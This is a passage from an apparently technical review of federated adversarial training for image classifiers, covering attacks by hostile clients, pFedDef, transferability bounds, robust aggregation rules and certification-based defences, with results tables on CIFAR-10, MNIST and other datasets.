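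A smoothness loss needs no pseudo-labels, but it needs a fixed target to stop a client's network from producing the same output for every image. The shared network from the start of the round could provide one, as it does in DBFAT. The client would then also learn the shared network's mistakes.

Contrastive learning does not use class predictions, but the negatives would come only from the client's own images. At a client with two equally common classes, about half of the negatives for any image would share its class, instead of the usual tenth on CIFAR-10, and the loss would push all of these away from the image. Adversarial contrastive learning also needs many more passes than supervised training, and weak devices are the least able to run them.

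Combining FARE with low-rank updates looks more practical. FARE's target is the original encoder's feature vector for the clean image, so it does not depend on which client holds the image. The loss is also a sum over individual images, so the weighted sum of the clients' losses equals the loss on the pooled data. With LoRA-FA, a client could compute the target by switching off the low-rank part, without storing a second encoder. Client drift would remain, because each client would still attack its own copy of the network.

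Results on pooled data cannot show how much these difficulties matter. A direct test would hide the labels of some clients and compare three networks under AutoAttack: one trained without those clients, one that uses their unlabelled images, and one trained with all the labels. The test should include both even and skewed splits, because skew affects all of these substitutes except possibly FARE's target.

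## Attackers among the clients

Most methods for federated adversarial training assume that every client is honest. A hostile client can take part in training honestly and then use its copy of the network to prepare adversarial examples that fool other clients, an attack called internal evasion. It can also send the server false updates that damage the shared network. Adversarial training helps against internal evasion, but making a network robust to changed inputs does not by itself protect it against false updates, which change its weights.

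### Why attacks transfer between clients

An outside attacker usually has to train a substitute network and hope that adversarial examples made for it also fool the target. With FedAvg, a hostile client already has the target, because all clients use the same network. The client can run PGD directly on that network, as researchers do when they measure robust accuracy.

If each client has its own network, the attack has to transfer from one to another. Let $g_A$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels for the attacker's and the victim's networks. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, compare the harm from a transferred attack with the harm from a direct one. For a small perturbation with a limited ℓ2 length, the ratio is

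$$R = \frac{g_A^\top g_V}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_V\|}$$

R is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The transferred attack does as much harm as a direct one when R is 1, and has no effect when R is 0. When R is negative, the attack increases the victim's confidence in the right answer. For two linear classifiers with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), R is −0.8, so an attack on one helps the other. Clients with similar data tend to learn similar decision boundaries, which brings R closer to 1.

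Li and colleagues studied attacks by former clients that had kept their training data but could not read the shared network, for example because an app encrypts it. The shared network was a ResNet-50 that 100 clients had trained without adversarial examples on even shares of CIFAR-10. The attackers trained a substitute network on their own data. With data from only three clients, more than 80% of the AutoAttack images that fooled the substitute also fooled the shared network, counting only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack.

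Attacks transferred less well when the clients' data differed more and when the server averaged more clients in each round. However, the substitute model in these tests was trained on pooled data, so part of the drop may come from the difference between pooled and federated training. An attacker can reduce that difference by imitating federated training, which raised the transfer rate to 99% when the attacker had data from enough clients.

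### pFedDef: a different network for each client

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed pFedDef, which combines adversarial training with personalised federated learning. It builds on FedEM, a method that treats each client's data as a mixture of a few hidden distributions. The clients jointly train one network $h_m$ for each distribution, and client c combines them with its own weights:

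$$h_c = \sum_m \pi_{c,m}\, h_m$$

In each round, a client estimates which distribution each of its examples came from, then updates its weights $\pi_{c,m}$ and the networks $h_m$. The server averages each $h_m$ over the clients. pFedDef adds PGD examples that each client makes with its own combined network. Clients with spare computing power perturb a larger share of their data to make up for clients that have similar data but less computing power.

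The experiments used 40 clients with non-IID data and three hidden distributions. The attack was 10-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, so the figures are not comparable with those for 8/255. For internal attacks, every client attacked all the others. External attacks came from a separately trained FedAvg network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | External attack | Internal attack |
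|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 2% | 0% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 38% | 33% |
| FedEM | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| FedAvg, adversarial | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| Each client alone, adversarial | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 62% | 48% |

With adversarial FedAvg, an external attack barely lowered accuracy, but an internal attack, made by a client, lowered it by 50 points. pFedDef raised accuracy under internal attack from 30% to 48%, but lowered it by 14 points on clean images and by 15 under external attack. Clients that trained alone lost little accuracy to either attack, but only because their networks already misclassified most images.

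Clean accuracy fell less on other datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, accuracy under internal attack rose from 18% to 35% with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under internal attack rose from 7% to 16%, and clean accuracy fell by 2 points. The CIFAR data may favour pFedDef, because Kim and colleagues created the split from three hidden distributions, as the method assumes. The CelebA result is better evidence because its split is more natural.

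A much simpler form of personalisation is for clients to train the adversarial FedAvg network for a few more rounds on their own data. This made the network about as robust to internal attacks as pFedDef, but too much extra training caused overfitting and lowered clean accuracy.

pFedDef hides less from an attacker than the term "personal model" suggests. Every client receives the three shared networks, so a hostile client lacks little more than the victim's mixture weights. Since the three weights add up to one, it has to guess only two numbers. Kim and colleagues tested groups of attackers that averaged the perturbations from their different networks, and pFedDef withstood them much better than FedEM did. A stronger test would search for a single perturbation that fools many possible mixtures at once.

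### How class proportions affect transfer

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) derives a link between label skew and how well adversarial examples transfer. The paper studies FedProx, a version of FedAvg with a penalty that keeps each client's weights close to the shared ones. It defines an adversarial example x′ as transferring well if its loss is nearly the same on the attacker's network $w_A$ and the victim's network $w_V$.

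Both networks start the round with the same weights. Each local step then moves them apart by an amount that depends on the clients' class shares, $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$. After m steps,

$$\big|\ell(w_A,x') - \ell(w_V,x')\big| \;\le\; \iota\,\eta \sum_c \big|p_V(c)-p_A(c)\big| \;\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} b^{\,j}\, G_j$$

Here η is the learning rate, ι limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, $G_j$ is the largest gradient at each step, and b is the factor by which an existing gap can grow in one step. This version corrects two slips in the published theorem, which adds the last two factors where the proof multiplies them and leaves out the absolute values, without which the sum over classes is always zero.

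The bound shows that clients with the same class proportions are vulnerable to each other's attacks, but clients with different proportions may also be vulnerable, because a large upper bound still permits a small gap. The bound also assumes that each class looks the same at every client, so it does not cover feature skew. In experiments, the gap in loss grew with the difference in class proportions, but the rank correlations were moderate, just over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets.

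The same study proposes a defence that combines adversarial training with an input filter. The filter uses singular value decomposition to split each image into patterns of different strength, and learns to weaken those that attacks exploit. Xiong and colleagues tested the defence against four kinds of transferred attack, each with 100 steps at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging of the four attacks, for a WideResNet-28-10.

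| Data | Adversarial training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even split | 86.0 / 78.2 | 86.4 / 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 74.5 / 45.7 | 77.5 / 54.1 |
| SVHN, even split | 95.7 / 54.9 | 95.5 / 56.5 |
| SVHN, skewed | 90.8 / 23.2 | 92.0 / 25.0 |

The filter helped in all four cases, adding 1.6 to 8.4 points under attack, and it added 1 to 5 points on a smaller network. Skewed data made the networks far less accurate under transferred attacks, although the clients differed more. Any protection from those differences was evidently smaller than the damage skew did to adversarial training.

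These figures probably overstate how safe the network is from a hostile client, because all four attacks were transferred. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, adversarial FedAvg scored 77% under a transferred attack and 30% under a direct one. A fair test would run AutoAttack directly on the network, including the filter.

### Robust aggregation

False updates need a different defence, because a plain average gives every client unlimited influence. Suppose five clients send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one weight. Their average is 10.84, so one hostile client has ruined it. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that discards unusual updates or gives them less weight. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, describe the common rules:

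- The median takes the middle value for each weight, which is 1.1 in the example.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. This also gives 1.1.
- Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.
- Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then takes their trimmed mean.

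None of these rules can stop internal evasion, because the attacker's updates are honest.

These defences all assume that honest updates resemble each other, and adversarial training weakens that assumption by increasing client drift. If honest values for a weight normally vary by 0.1, a false value must stay within roughly that range to look normal. If adversarial training triples the variation, a hostile client can push the weight three times as far without standing out. A stricter filter would discard more honest clients, especially those with rare classes. Lorica's filter has the same problem.

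Ordinary federated learning has a milder form of this problem. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) criticises standard rules for not fully accounting for differences in clients' data, and its defence switches between rules. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, includes steps that make honest updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. These steps might also offset the extra variation from adversarial training, but the combination would need testing.

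### Robust aggregation with adversarial training

In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* called work on combined defences against training-time and test-time attacks speculative and largely unexplored. A year later, Zizzo and colleagues tested three aggregation rules with adversarial training. They used 51 clients with similar data, and as many hostile clients as each rule is designed to tolerate. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the hostile clients sent false updates that stayed within normal variation. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

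| Rule | Hostile clients | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 99.1 / 90.9 | 88.7 / 69.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 99.0 / 92.8 | 85.1 / 69.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 94.0 / 46.2 | 70.0 / 50.5 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 99.1 / 92.7 | 88.9 / 70.0 |
| Bulyan | 12 | 96.6 / 79.0 | 78.1 / 60.1 |
| Krum | 0 | 97.4 / 81.8 | 85.5 / 70.0 |
| Krum | 24 | 88.4 / 0.3 | 77.3 / 4.2 |

Without hostile clients, the trimmed mean and Bulyan reduced robustness by almost nothing. This is remarkable for the trimmed mean, which used only the 3 of 51 values closest to the median. Training can apparently discard most updates when clients have similar data, but the experiment does not show whether it could do so when their data is skewed.

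With hostile clients, robust accuracy on MNIST fell much further than clean accuracy. When the server used the trimmed mean, clean accuracy fell 5 points and robust accuracy fell 47 points, to 46.2%. That was the peak, and robust accuracy dropped quickly afterwards. A server that monitors only clean accuracy could therefore miss most of the damage.

Krum's failure was harder to detect. Krum keeps a single update, which let the attackers replace the shared network with one that only seemed robust. This network scored 82.0% on MNIST under the standard PGD test because its gradients were too small for PGD to use. An attack that corrected for the small gradients lowered the score to 0.3%. AutoAttack should expose such a network more reliably than PGD.

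Zizzo and colleagues concluded that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection. But they tested Bulyan against 12 hostile clients and the trimmed mean against 24, so the comparison does not show that Bulyan is the better rule. They also did not repeat the attacks with ordinary training or measure how much the honest updates varied. Their results show that attackers can easily damage robust accuracy, but not how much of the damage is due to the extra variation that adversarial training adds to honest updates.

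Adversarial training may give some protection against crude false updates. Kim and colleagues had 10 of their 40 clients scramble their training labels. This lowered the clean accuracy of FedAvg and FedEM, but the adversarially trained versions largely withstood it. However, the researchers warn that pFedDef may be fragile against clients that upload large amounts of noise, and that existing robust rules may not suit it because the server averages several networks.

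### When hostile clients are the majority in a round

Robust rules also fail if too many clients in a round are hostile. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them hostile, and picked five at random for each round. The median tolerates two hostile clients out of five, but at least three are hostile in almost a quarter of these rounds. Even if only a tenth of all clients were hostile, this would happen about once in 120 rounds.

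Their defence checks the new network after each round, using the server's own images. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs over every perturbation within a given limit, and certifies an image if the bounds guarantee the correct class for all of those perturbations. The server also measures clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. It rejects the round if any accuracy falls below 90% of its previous value, or if a loss based on the certified bounds changes by more than 10%.

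The table compares an unaltered CIFAR-10 network with two that attackers altered. One has hidden gradients, and the other has a backdoor, a secret pattern that makes it fail.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Certified, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 40.2% | 60% |
| Hidden gradients | 78.4% | 44.2% | 0% |
| Backdoor | 74.7% | 32.5% | 41% |

The network with hidden gradients scores better than the honest one on both ordinary tests, and only certification reveals that it was altered. The backdoored network would already fail the server's PGD check. On MNIST, both altered networks passed the ordinary tests, but both had zero certified accuracy at a limit of 0.1, compared with 91.4% for the honest network.

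Zizzo and colleagues then gave the attackers the images that the server would use for certification. On MNIST, the attack stalled at 500 images after 72 hours of computation, while the server could check 1,000. The more images the attackers' network had to pass certification on, the more robust it actually became. On CIFAR-10, the attackers could not produce a working network.

The defence needs trusted data on the server and assumes that attackers cannot work together over many rounds to lower the network's scores a little at a time. Certification is slow, and the CIFAR-10 test used a small network and only 100 certified images. The clients held random shares of the data, so the test does not show how often the 10% limit would reject honest updates from clients with skewed data.

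Kritharakis and colleagues use trusted data on the server in a simpler way. The server measures the loss of each client's network on this data, splits the networks into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. In tests with ten clients, this method did better than the mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum against flipped labels, reversed updates and added noise. The method can work even when most clients are hostile.

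Those tests did not involve adversarial training, where loss on clean images would be a poor guide. The network with hidden gradients was almost 6 points more accurate on clean images than the honestly trained one, so the server might well favour it. SFAT has a related weakness. It gives more weight to clients that report a low adversarial loss, so a hostile client could gain influence by reporting a falsely low number.
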